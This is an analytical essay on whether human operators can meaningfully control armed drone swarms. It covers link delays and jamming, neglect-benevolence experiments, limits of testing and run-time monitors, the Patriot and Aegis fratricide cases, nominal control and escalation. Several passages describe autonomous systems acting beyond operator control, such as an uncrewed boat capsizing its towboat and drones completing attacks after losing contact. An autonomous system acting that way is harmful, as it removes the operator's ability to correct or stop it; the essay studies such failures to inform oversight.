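An ordinary radio link can carry video from one drone at two megabits per second, but a hundred drones would need 200 megabits per second. Designers therefore have the drones send less, such as only their positions, or have a leader summarise its neighbours' reports. Relaying reports through a leader takes time, and Verbruggen cites research which found that in most situations nobody can expect reliable contact with every node.

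The delays also differ from drone to drone. If two drones fly at 20 metres per second and their last position reports are one and six seconds old, they may be 20 and 120 metres from where the map shows them. The map may therefore show the operator a formation the drones never flew in. Meanwhile, the swarm keeps reacting, and Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018) note in their survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* that a swarm's decision cycle is normally orders of magnitude faster than a person's.

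Jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, can cut off the operator without stopping the swarm, because a jammer too weak to block signals between nearby drones may still block those from a distant operator. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a drone receives a neighbour 100 metres away 10,000 times more strongly than an equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away.

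A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers six kilometres during a five-minute loss of contact. If it could have flown in any direction, it may be anywhere within a circle of about 113 square kilometres. A target truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would move about four kilometres in the same time, so the operator's information about its position would also be out of date.

### How simple rules produce group behaviour

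During those five minutes, the swarm's behaviour depends on how its nodes react to one another. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, simulated 40 ground robots that form a flock by following a combination of rules, none of which describes a flock. The rules are simple enough to work through by hand. When the operator orders a direction, each robot turns towards it, but with a random error because it misjudges its own orientation. Every two seconds, it then averages its heading with those of its neighbours. With a separate command, the operator can make robots move apart when closer than 1.5 metres and together when more than three metres apart.

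For example, three drones that use the averaging rule might fly at 20 metres per second. The operator orders them north, but because of their errors they set off 30 degrees west of north, 10 degrees east of north and 50 degrees east of north. If all three are within range of one another, they settle on the average and fly together 10 degrees east of north, a small error. If the first drone starts just out of range, it keeps flying 30 degrees west of north while the other two settle on 30 degrees east. After five minutes, the first drone is six kilometres from the other two. The drones had the same program and the same order in both cases, and differed only in their starting positions.

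A sensible rule can also become dangerous in some surroundings, even with a single vehicle. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes a US Navy test in California in June 2025. A support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out to sea when someone on the dock accidentally unlocked the uncrewed boat's autonomy mode. The software required it to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, including the towboat it was still tied to. The uncrewed boat sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat. The captain had no way to take over the drone and ended up in the water.

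The distance rule explains why the boat tried to get away, but not why it then turned and sped back towards the towboat. Another crew rescued the captain. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

### Orders that arrive too soon

A swarm can do better if its operator waits before sending a new order, because the order may interrupt the robots before they have finished responding to the last one. Researchers call this *neglect benevolence*. Verbruggen gives the example of a partly scattered swarm that scatters further when it receives repeated orders to join up. Fan-out calculations, by contrast, assume that a robot does worse the longer its operator leaves it alone.

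Walker and colleagues looked for the effect with 21 volunteers, who each guided the 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field with 40 hidden targets. At least six robots had to detect a target at once for it to count as found, so it was important to keep the swarm together. Each volunteer worked once without delay and once with a ten-second delay in each direction. In a further trial with the same delay, the display predicted where the robots would be when an order took effect.

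| | Commands sent | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Connectivity here is calculated from the network of robots within range of one another. It is zero when the swarm has split and rises as the network becomes harder to split. People who had to wait for results sent fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues consider this considerable support for neglect benevolence.

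The volunteers still found the most targets when there was no delay, so the experiment is stronger evidence that frequent orders loosen a swarm than that waiting improves a mission. The predictive display recovered most of the loss caused by the delay. Results with the display did not differ significantly from those without delay, but with 21 people a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

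*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provided stronger evidence. It proved mathematically that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, in which each node's movement is a weighted sum of quantities such as its neighbours' positions, and gave a method for calculating the best moment to send an order. Thome (2014) demonstrated the effect with physical robots in a student project of the same name. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), volunteers redirecting a swarm from one shape to another learned to send the order close to the best moment, and displays showing how far the nodes had agreed could improve their performance.

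An operator can also do harm by having too much influence. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated robots that choose a site the way honeybees choose a nest. The best site lay behind traps that destroyed any robot entering them, and a simulated operator, unaware of the traps, kept placing beacons to attract robots there. With a weak beacon, which affected only robots already exploring nearby, the swarm lost at most 21 per cent of its members. With a stronger beacon, which also sent out robots waiting at the base, it lost at least 80 per cent.

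These findings are not a reason to delay an emergency stop. An order to regroup works only once the drones have coordinated, but a drone can break off a dive or disarm its warhead without its neighbours. Walker and colleagues gave their volunteers such a stop command, which cut each robot's motors, but did not report how it performed. With their ten-second delay, an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second would cover another 200 metres before the order reached it. The operator's screen would show it flying on for 400 metres, so the stop might appear to have failed.

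If an order to stop reaches only some of the drones, the others may treat the stopped drones as lost and attack the targets assigned to them, because a swarm reassigns the tasks of lost drones. To prevent this, the drones that received the order would have to pass it on and mark their targets as cancelled. The drones would also need to check that the order came from the operator, or an enemy could stop the swarm with a forged one.

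Verbruggen cites swarm engineers who think it may be difficult to abort a mission once a swarm acts dangerously. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, argues that because emergent behaviour is unpredictable, neither a human on the loop nor programming in advance can eliminate the risk of unintended engagements. That is true, but a stop command that each drone obeys individually can reduce the risk without anyone having to predict the group's behaviour. The command needs a working link and an operator who notices the danger in time.

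### Why testing each drone does not verify the swarm

Engineers can check that a single drone holds its course, keeps its distance and responds to a signal, but Verbruggen explains that they cannot verify a swarm by checking each drone's programming, because the group's behaviour also depends on how the drones affect one another.

In one of the honeybee simulations, Ashcraft and colleagues placed poorer sites between the base and the better ones. Robots returned to the base to report as soon as they found any site, so fewer reached the better sites beyond. The swarm chose the best site in 55 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when nothing blocked the way. Every robot followed its rules, so testing the robots individually would have found no fault.

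The number of possible interactions grows faster than the swarm. A group of n drones contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, or 45 for 10 drones and 4,950 for 100. If each of the 100 drones reacts only to its five nearest neighbours, at most 500 pairs interact at any moment, but the pairs change as the drones move. The number of combined states grows faster still. If each drone can be in one of five modes, such as searching or returning, 10 drones have nearly ten million combinations of modes. For 100 drones, the number of combinations has 70 digits, without counting differences in position, wind or lost messages.

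Testers therefore sample a few situations and hope that the rest are similar. A failure that occurs in one mission out of a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a hundred test runs. The test runs may also be easier than a real mission. Verbruggen found that researchers test most swarms in simulations or controlled laboratories, without the noise and environmental conditions that cause much of the unpredictability. When a fault appears, engineers may be unable to recreate it because they do not know the exact combination of states that caused it.

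Field demonstrations have a similar weakness. Hälterlein recounts a 2016 Pentagon test of 103 small Perdix drones, in which a few seemed to crash and the others rearranged themselves to maintain coverage. The test is good evidence that the swarm could survive some losses, but it doesn't show much about how the swarm would behave under jamming or attack. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2016 that it would be hard to predict whether a swarm's adaptive responses would be "beneficial or detrimental to a military mission".

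Two opposing swarms would be harder still to test, because neither side knows the other's rules. If each has 100 drones, the number of pairs rises to 19,900, 10,000 of which contain one drone from each side. Suppose both sides have programmed their swarms to send two drones towards every enemy drone that approaches. If one drone strays, two come to meet it, and the other swarm sends four in response. If each response takes a second, 64 drones are heading for the enemy after six seconds. Neither side's programmers wanted a mass attack, and both teams could have tested their own swarm many times without seeing one. A cap on the number of drones that may respond would end this spiral, but the designers would have to think of it beforehand.

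### Safeguards that work without a link

Some engineers hope to replace sampling with *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a model of the swarm can never enter a forbidden state, such as two drones closer than five metres. Verbruggen considers this difficult but not fundamentally impossible. Classic models often fail in practice because messages arrive at different times, no drone has information about the whole swarm, and designers add randomness to keep the drones from all doing the same thing at once.

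The proof by Nagavalli and colleagues shows that exact statements about a group are possible when its rules are simple enough. But a rule that takes effect only below a certain distance, as most collision avoidance does, is not linear, so the proof does not automatically cover it. An armed force that insisted on proofs would have to accept simpler tactics. It would also have to redo the proofs after changing the software, which is a serious drawback in a war where the enemy adapts every few weeks.

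A more modest safeguard is a *run-time monitor*, a program on each drone that compares the drone's position, speed or distance from others with fixed limits and triggers a fallback when it exceeds one. Engineers do not have to predict how the swarm might leave its area, because the monitor only has to detect that a drone is leaving. But a monitor on one drone cannot detect a problem that is visible only in the whole group, such as six drones attacking the same vehicle. If the limits are too tight, the monitor also takes drones out of a mission that was going well.

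Limits on area and duration apply the same idea to a whole mission. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. If it has lost its link, it can't obtain that input, so it must end the engagement.

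A time limit is more dependable than a geographic boundary because it needs only a clock. To stay inside a boundary, a drone needs its position, and a jammer may block satellite navigation along with the radio link. If the drone then steers by compass with an error of five degrees, it will be about 500 metres off course after six kilometres. Planners can allow for this error by shrinking the approved area, but then the swarm cannot attack real targets near the edge. A short time limit likewise makes drones turn away from targets they were about to reach.

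Designers must also decide what each drone does when contact fails. Every option has a military cost and a danger:

| Behaviour on loss of contact | Military cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The enemy can end an attack by jamming it, and may follow the drones to their launch site | Armed drones fly back towards their own troops |
| Loiter | The drones use up their batteries and are easier to shoot down | They remain armed overhead and still need a rule for when power runs low |
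| Land | The force loses the drones, perhaps to the enemy | People on the ground may find live explosives |
| Continue | The attack goes on, possibly against a target that has moved | Nobody can correct a mistake or cancel the attack |

Stopping is not always safe either. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* describes a US Navy exercise in May 2025 in which drone boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled and became a potential hazard to other vessels. The Navy had been trying to launch 30 of them, and crews were towing boats to shore until nine the next morning. The Japan Times (2025) reported that in a test that July, one drone boat stalled and another company's boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Neither report attributes the failures to a lost radio link, but a boat that stops when it loses contact would be the same kind of obstacle. The other vehicles in a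 swarm need a rule for avoiding those that have stopped.

Some weapons can already continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Ukrainian quadcopters that struck Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course and complete the attack after losing the signal. Russia's V2U attack drone reportedly goes further by choosing its own targets without a link. Helsing, the German maker of the HX-2, says the drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a signal. Hälterlein warns against taking such claims from manufacturers at face value. Even if the HX-2 does all this reliably, that doesn't show that it attacks the right targets.

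### The dilemma of jamming

Jamming is one of the main military reasons for giving drones more autonomy. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because the United States may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A swarm that needs constant contact would be of little use there, and the enemy could stop an attack by jamming any swarm that always returns when it loses contact. The commentary would place human judgement before launch, when a person authorises the use of force.

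The operator cannot correct the swarm while the link is down, and the enemy can choose when to jam it. If civilians enter the area or the swarm misidentifies a vehicle, an operator who would have cancelled the attack cannot do so. Greater autonomy keeps the swarm useful under jamming, but it does not restore the operator's control. Judgement before launch is a good substitute for that control only while the situation stays close to what the commander expected.

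One compromise is to let drones that lose contact finish attacks on targets a person has already chosen, but not select new ones. An older version of the Pentagon directive, replaced in 2023, required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not engage targets after losing contact unless an authorised operator had already selected them. This restriction hinders the attacker little when the target is a radar station or a parked aircraft, but if the targets move, most of the swarm may find nothing it is allowed to attack.

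The compromise also depends on what counts as a chosen target. Just Security gives the example of a swarm launched to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. An operator with a link to the swarm could look at the new situation and decide, but if there is no link, the designers or the commander must have settled the question before launch. In July 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and Just Security urged that the update specify how tightly an operator must define such a group.

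## The argument that human control prevents accidents

An armed swarm needs a safeguard because it will sometimes attack the wrong target, and one fault can affect many drones at once. Supporters of human control argue that a person can be that safeguard by noticing an error and stopping the attack. This works only if the person has the time, information and means to step in.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sets out the argument in detail, but for autonomous weapons in general. The accidents that both sides cite involved air defence missiles, so they are only analogies for swarms. The direct evidence on swarms comes from simulations, exercises and a few weapons tests. In the exercise at Fort Campbell, the commanders never had to decide whether to kill anyone.

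### Swarms will make mistakes

The Golden Horde test of December 2020, one of the few trials of weapons that coordinate with each other, ended with a hit on the wrong target. Testing can remove some faults, but engineers cannot test every state a swarm may enter. Scharre cites industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, or 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing. Even at the lowest rate, a program of a million lines would contain 100 errors. Most may be harmless, but armed forces use their weapons often enough for rare failures to matter. A weapon that wrongly attacks friendly forces once in 10,000 encounters would do so about 100 times in a campaign with a million encounters.

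Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*. Perrow argued that serious accidents are rare but eventually inevitable in systems with many interacting parts, where one failure sets off the next before anyone can respond. A swarm fits this description because its drones react to one another within seconds. Requiring a person to approve each attack slows the chain of failures and gives people a chance to interrupt it.

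People make mistakes too, and Scharre accepts that a machine may make fewer under normal conditions. But the argument requires only that a person and a machine together cause less harm than the machine alone, which is possible even if the person is less accurate. Suppose a swarm proposes 1,000 strikes, of which ten are wrong. An operator who rejects eight of the wrong strikes and 50 of the correct ones reduces the number of wrong attacks from ten to two, but the swarm misses 50 targets.

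This trade-off is usually good for an attacking force, which can come back for a missed tank, but one wrong rejection could be fatal for a ship under missile attack. A commentary in War on the Rocks gives ship self-defence as an example of a task that can go worse with a human in the loop than without one. The example is convincing, but it supports automatic defence against missiles much more than automatic attack by swarms.

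### One fault in a hundred drones

Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target during a mission. If the errors are independent, for instance because each comes from one drone's dirty lens or loose cable, the chance that no drone errs is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 63 per cent.

The errors could also come from a single fault in the drones' shared software, such as a tendency to classify buses with roof racks as missile launchers. If each mission has a 1 per cent chance of triggering the fault, then on average every drone errs in one mission out of 100 and none errs in the other 99.

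| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one drone errs | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Chance that all 100 drones err | practically zero | 1 per cent |
| Average number of errors per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Errors in a mission that goes wrong | usually one or two | 100 |

The two swarms have the same average error rate, so a buyer who compared only averages would see no difference between them. Real swarms will have both kinds of error, and a shared fault will rarely affect every drone, because not all of them will encounter a bus with a roof rack.

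Shared faults occur in military aircraft. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The aircraft had the same software and met the same condition, which testers had overlooked.

A swarm's designers could try to prevent errors by having the drones check one another. If three drones look at a target and at least two must agree, independent error rates of 1 per cent each give a combined error rate of about 0.03 per cent. But three drones with the same faulty software will all mistake a bus for a launcher, so the vote doesn't protect against a shared fault. Giving half the swarm different software would help. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of a fault, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 2 per cent, but almost every such failure would be confined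 to half the swarm. The developer would have to build and test two programs, and both could still fail if their training data had the same gap.

Scharre argues that machines can share a fault, whereas human judgement varies enough that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. That is a good argument for having many people on a battlefield, but it applies less well to a swarm, where one operator may direct a hundred drones. If that operator draws the attack area around the wrong village, all the drones share the mistake. Having a second person check the area before launch would restore a little of the variety in judgement.

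### When a person can limit the damage

How much a person can help depends on what Scharre calls *damage potential*, the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it. Damage potential rises with the power of the warhead, the number of shots, the speed of the attacks, the range, and the time between the failure and the correction.

The effect of human control on accidents in a swarm often depends most on whether the operator can intervene in time. If a faulty swarm of 100 drones attacks once every ten seconds and the operator needs a minute to notice and halt it, about six attacks go wrong instead of 100. If all the drones dive within five seconds, the operator can't stop any of them. A commander can avoid this by releasing the drones ten at a time and examining the results before sending the next group. A fault then causes at most ten wrong attacks, however slowly the operator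 reacts.

Human supervision may be more useful when drones share a fault than when they fail independently. If a software fault causes one drone in a swarm of 100 to attack a bus, the other 99 may make the same mistake, and a supervisor who sees the first attack could stop them. If the cause is a dirty lens on that one drone, stopping the others prevents little, since most of them are working properly.

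The operator has to recognise the warning, though. An operator who catches 80 per cent of errors would miss about 20 out of 100 if each error looked different. But if the software mislabels the same kind of bus 100 times, an operator who accepts the first label will probably accept the rest, so there may be a one-in-five chance that all 100 errors go through. Showing the operator the original image beside the label would help, because the image does not depend on the software's classification.

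Scharre compares several weapons that attack radar stations to show that the same error can cause different amounts of damage. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose location the crew already knows or suspects. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one wrong target, and after a mistake the operator can decide to launch no more. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to fire them could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. A swarm of single-use drones launched together poses a similar risk, because all of them are already in the air when the first one errs.

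Scharre also describes an episode from the Kosovo war that shows how a person can prevent an accident when conditions are good. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a remotely steered weapon at the supposed location of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's camera became clear, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

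The officer had nine seconds to make a judgement about one weapon, using a live picture. If ten drones had approached ten buildings at once, the officer would have had to make ten such judgements in the same nine seconds.

Designers can narrow the person's task. The American C-RAM system defends bases against rockets, artillery and mortar shells. Its software tracks the incoming rounds, aims the gun and blocks fire near friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre considers this combination close to ideal, and it is a useful model for swarms when the person's task is as narrow. A quick confirmation is less useful for harder judgments, such as whether a man beside a truck is a soldier or a farmer.

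Scharre compares such arrangements to chess teams of people and computers, but notes that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected people to stop being useful in slower games too as computers improved. If target recognition improves in the same way, the case for human review will depend less on how well people identify objects and more on whether they notice that the situation has changed.

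### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people, although human operators were supervising it both times.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot missile system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army over more than 35 years, learned from one of its engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and identification is harder. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.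 That changed after crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army came to trust it.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its identification system, which should have answered a coded radio challenge, had failed without any warning in the cockpit. The software of a Patriot missile battery classified the aircraft as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide what to do. They fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

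The British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists several causes besides the silent identification system. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

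*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command also investigated and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. According to Scharre, the battery needed human approval to fire. The accident therefore happened with a person in the loop who had followed the rules.

Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before a missile could launch, but the system could stay in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The order was meant to make the crews prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The missile flew towards the false target and then hit a nearby American F/A-18,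 which its seeker had probably found, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the whole campaign and considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, and the board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control. It also noted that the identification system had performed just as badly in many training exercises and nobody had fixed it.

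Scharre argues that people nevertheless kept the two accidents from becoming mass fratricide, because they could halt the system and change how they used it. The record partly supports this. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force required the batteries to get its permission before firing, and Patriot launched no more missiles in the campaign. But this was ten days after the Tornado was shot down, and a precaution that commanders introduced in between helped cause the second accident. Hawley adds that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came, since asking permission would often have taken too long. A swarm may finish its attack in a few minutes, so its operators could learn from a first mistake only if the attack had pauses.

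### Automation bias

Automation bias helps explain why human approval was a weak safeguard in the Tornado engagement. An operator who sees the software give the correct answer many times gradually stops checking. Checking takes effort and usually confirms what the screen shows, while questioning a correct warning can delay the response to a real missile. The Army also discouraged doubt, and its investigators later criticised the Patriot community for trusting the system without question.

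Operators who rarely do a task themselves also lose the skill to check it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on officers who had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. The briefing concluded that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft "have atrophied". A general told Hawley's laboratory that the officers' working day was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

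A system's high overall accuracy can encourage the bias. Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But it engaged only 11 targets, so those two were 18 per cent of its engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A crew member who thought the system was almost always right would have badly overestimated its reliability when it recommended firing.

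The same arithmetic applies to a swarm that searches a city. Suppose the city contains four enemy tanks and 4,000 civilian vehicles. The software finds all four tanks and correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of the civilian vehicles. It mistakes the other four civilian vehicles for tanks, so half of the eight targets it proposes are wrong. An operator who has read "99.9 per cent accurate" in the manual will expect hardly any errors. A display that showed the share of proposed targets expected to be false would be more useful.

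Hawley recommends training crews on difficult cases, so that they learn from experience when to trust the system and when to double-check it. After 2003, the Army added situations like the two shootdowns to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not made the training substantially longer, and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests when events departed from the script.

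Some military organisations have done better with other dangerous machines. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. In 1963 it introduced a strict safety programme for submarine design, materials and testing, and by 2003 it had not lost a submarine certified under that programme. Scharre doubts that every force with autonomous weapons could match this record. Matching it would be even harder with cheap drones, because forces want them in large numbers and change their software often.

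Operators can also trust a machine too little. Hawley writes that people who insist on controlling every engagement would fall behind during a mass ballistic missile attack, and accepts that such attacks call for a high level of automation.

### Two shootdowns by Aegis ships

Verbruggen, drawing on Scharre's book *Army of None*, writes that commanders of Aegis warships have more influence than Patriot crews because they have their own mission rules and a physical key. Hawley supports this contrast, describing Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

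The second Patriot accident shows why the difference matters. Keeping the launchers on standby was an improvised way to require a human decision before firing, but the officer who took them off standby either did not know or had forgotten that doing so would fire a missile. A commander who has written the rules is more likely to know what will happen.

But giving people more control has not prevented Aegis ships from shooting down the wrong aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Crew members mistook the airliner for a fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the Aegis data showed it climbing. The captain authorised the launch, and two missiles destroyed the aircraft about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

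The crew of the Vincennes had correct data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but reported that it was descending. Navy investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack might have distorted how the crew read the data. This is a serious problem for the argument that human control prevents accidents, because automation bias cannot explain an error that the crew would have avoided by trusting the machine. A display that made the climb obvious might have helped. A rule requiring someone outside the fight to confirm the identification might also have helped, if there had been time.

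In December 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake. While defending an aircraft carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement, they mistook a returning American F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed within two aircraft lengths of another F/A-18.

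The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification system and data link had been failing, and the crew members on watch did not know the identification system was down. People aboard ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so the crews had had little practice working together. The investigators concluded that the captain had made the wrong decision given all the information available, but also that the captain understood the situation poorly and the team could not correct that understanding.

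The Gettysburg case is better recent evidence on human decisions at high tempo than most commentary, because investigators reconstructed what the crew did. But the ship was under attack, whereas a swarm sent to attack a parked column of tanks can usually wait another minute, so its operator may have more time than the captain did. The operator may also have to judge dozens of proposals alone, while the captain had a whole team and only a few aircraft to decide about.

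### When control becomes nominal

Some critics doubt that a formal human role in air defence amounts to control. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air defence systems with automated or autonomous features, as well as well-known failures, including the downing of the Iran Air flight. In Bode's summary, decades of developing, testing and using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations. The danger is that states will treat this reduced control as an acceptable standard for newer weapons. A government could then call a swarm human-controlled because an operator presses a button, as operators already do in air defence.

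Hawley reached a similar view from inside the Army. American policy required "positive human control" of automated air defence for about 20 years without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, officials could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

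This is a strong criticism of treating a person's presence as proof of safety, but it does not show that human control cannot work. Specific conditions allowed the F-15E crew over Kosovo to stop a mistaken attack, and a designer can try to reproduce them. Removing the nominal operator would not solve the problem by itself, because the software would still make the errors that the operator failed to catch.

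The same concern came up in Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing on military AI and human rights. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the testimony of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Mysyshyn told the lawmakers. Mysyshyn argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation, and cited Ukraine, where AI has shortened some decisions from hours to minutes.

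The hearing dealt mainly with AI that recommends targets, not with swarms. Mysyshyn came closest to swarms when questioning whether someone supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it causes harm. The five witnesses came from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Their testimony gives a reason to measure how well human review works at this speed, but does not measure it. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

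An armed force could measure how well operators catch targeting errors by inserting known false targets into realistic exercises and counting how many the operators reject. If they approve 95 out of 100, their control is only nominal. The test would have to run at the pace of a real attack and after hours of uneventful work, because rested operators who expect a test will do unusually well. It should also include valid targets, or an operator could pass by rejecting everything.

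Nominal control can also put the blame on people who had little power to prevent an accident. Hawley recounts that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not ending the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action. The captain of the Gettysburg had more power over events, and the Navy's investigators held that the captain could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew.

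Punishing an operator does not fix a fault that many weapons share. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy found that the identification problem existed across its surface ships, not only in cruisers. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis. If the investigators had examined only the captain's decision, other crews would have kept relying on the same faulty system.

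## The argument that human control prevents escalation

If a faulty swarm kills soldiers of a neighbouring state, their government may think the attack was deliberate and strike back. Supporters of human control argue that a person can prevent this by stopping the attack or by foreseeing that a mission will provoke a dangerous response. How much a person helps depends on how the crisis escalates.

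*Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. Woodhams and Borrie (2018), in *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, distinguish three kinds, which a swarm near a disputed border can illustrate. In *deliberate escalation*, a commander sends the swarm across the border to bomb an ammunition depot, knowing that the neighbour will regard this as a serious step. In *accidental escalation*, a software fault sends the drones across the border and they attack a truck, which nobody planned. In *inadvertent escalation*, the commander intends something fairly harmless, such as filming the neighbour's trenches from the home side, but the neighbour thinks an attack has begun and opens fire.

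An operator with good control of the swarm can often prevent the accident, but in the filming flight the swarm did exactly what the commander wanted. Human control prevents inadvertent escalation only if the commander has thought about how the flight looks to the neighbour, and it does not stop a commander who wants to escalate.

It also matters which person is in control, because an officer can fire without the approval of leaders who are trying to avoid a war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow and nearly triggered American strikes on the island's air defences, as Lin-Greenberg recounts in *Wargame of Drones* (2022).

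### An adversary misreads the swarm

Operators find it hard to follow the state of their own swarm, and Verbruggen points out that an adversary will find it harder still. A radar operator across the border may see forty dots without knowing whether the drones carry cameras or explosives. If the drones spread out, they may be starting a search or surrounding a base. A probe, meant to find out which radars switch on and how fast the defenders react, looks like an attack until the drones turn back.

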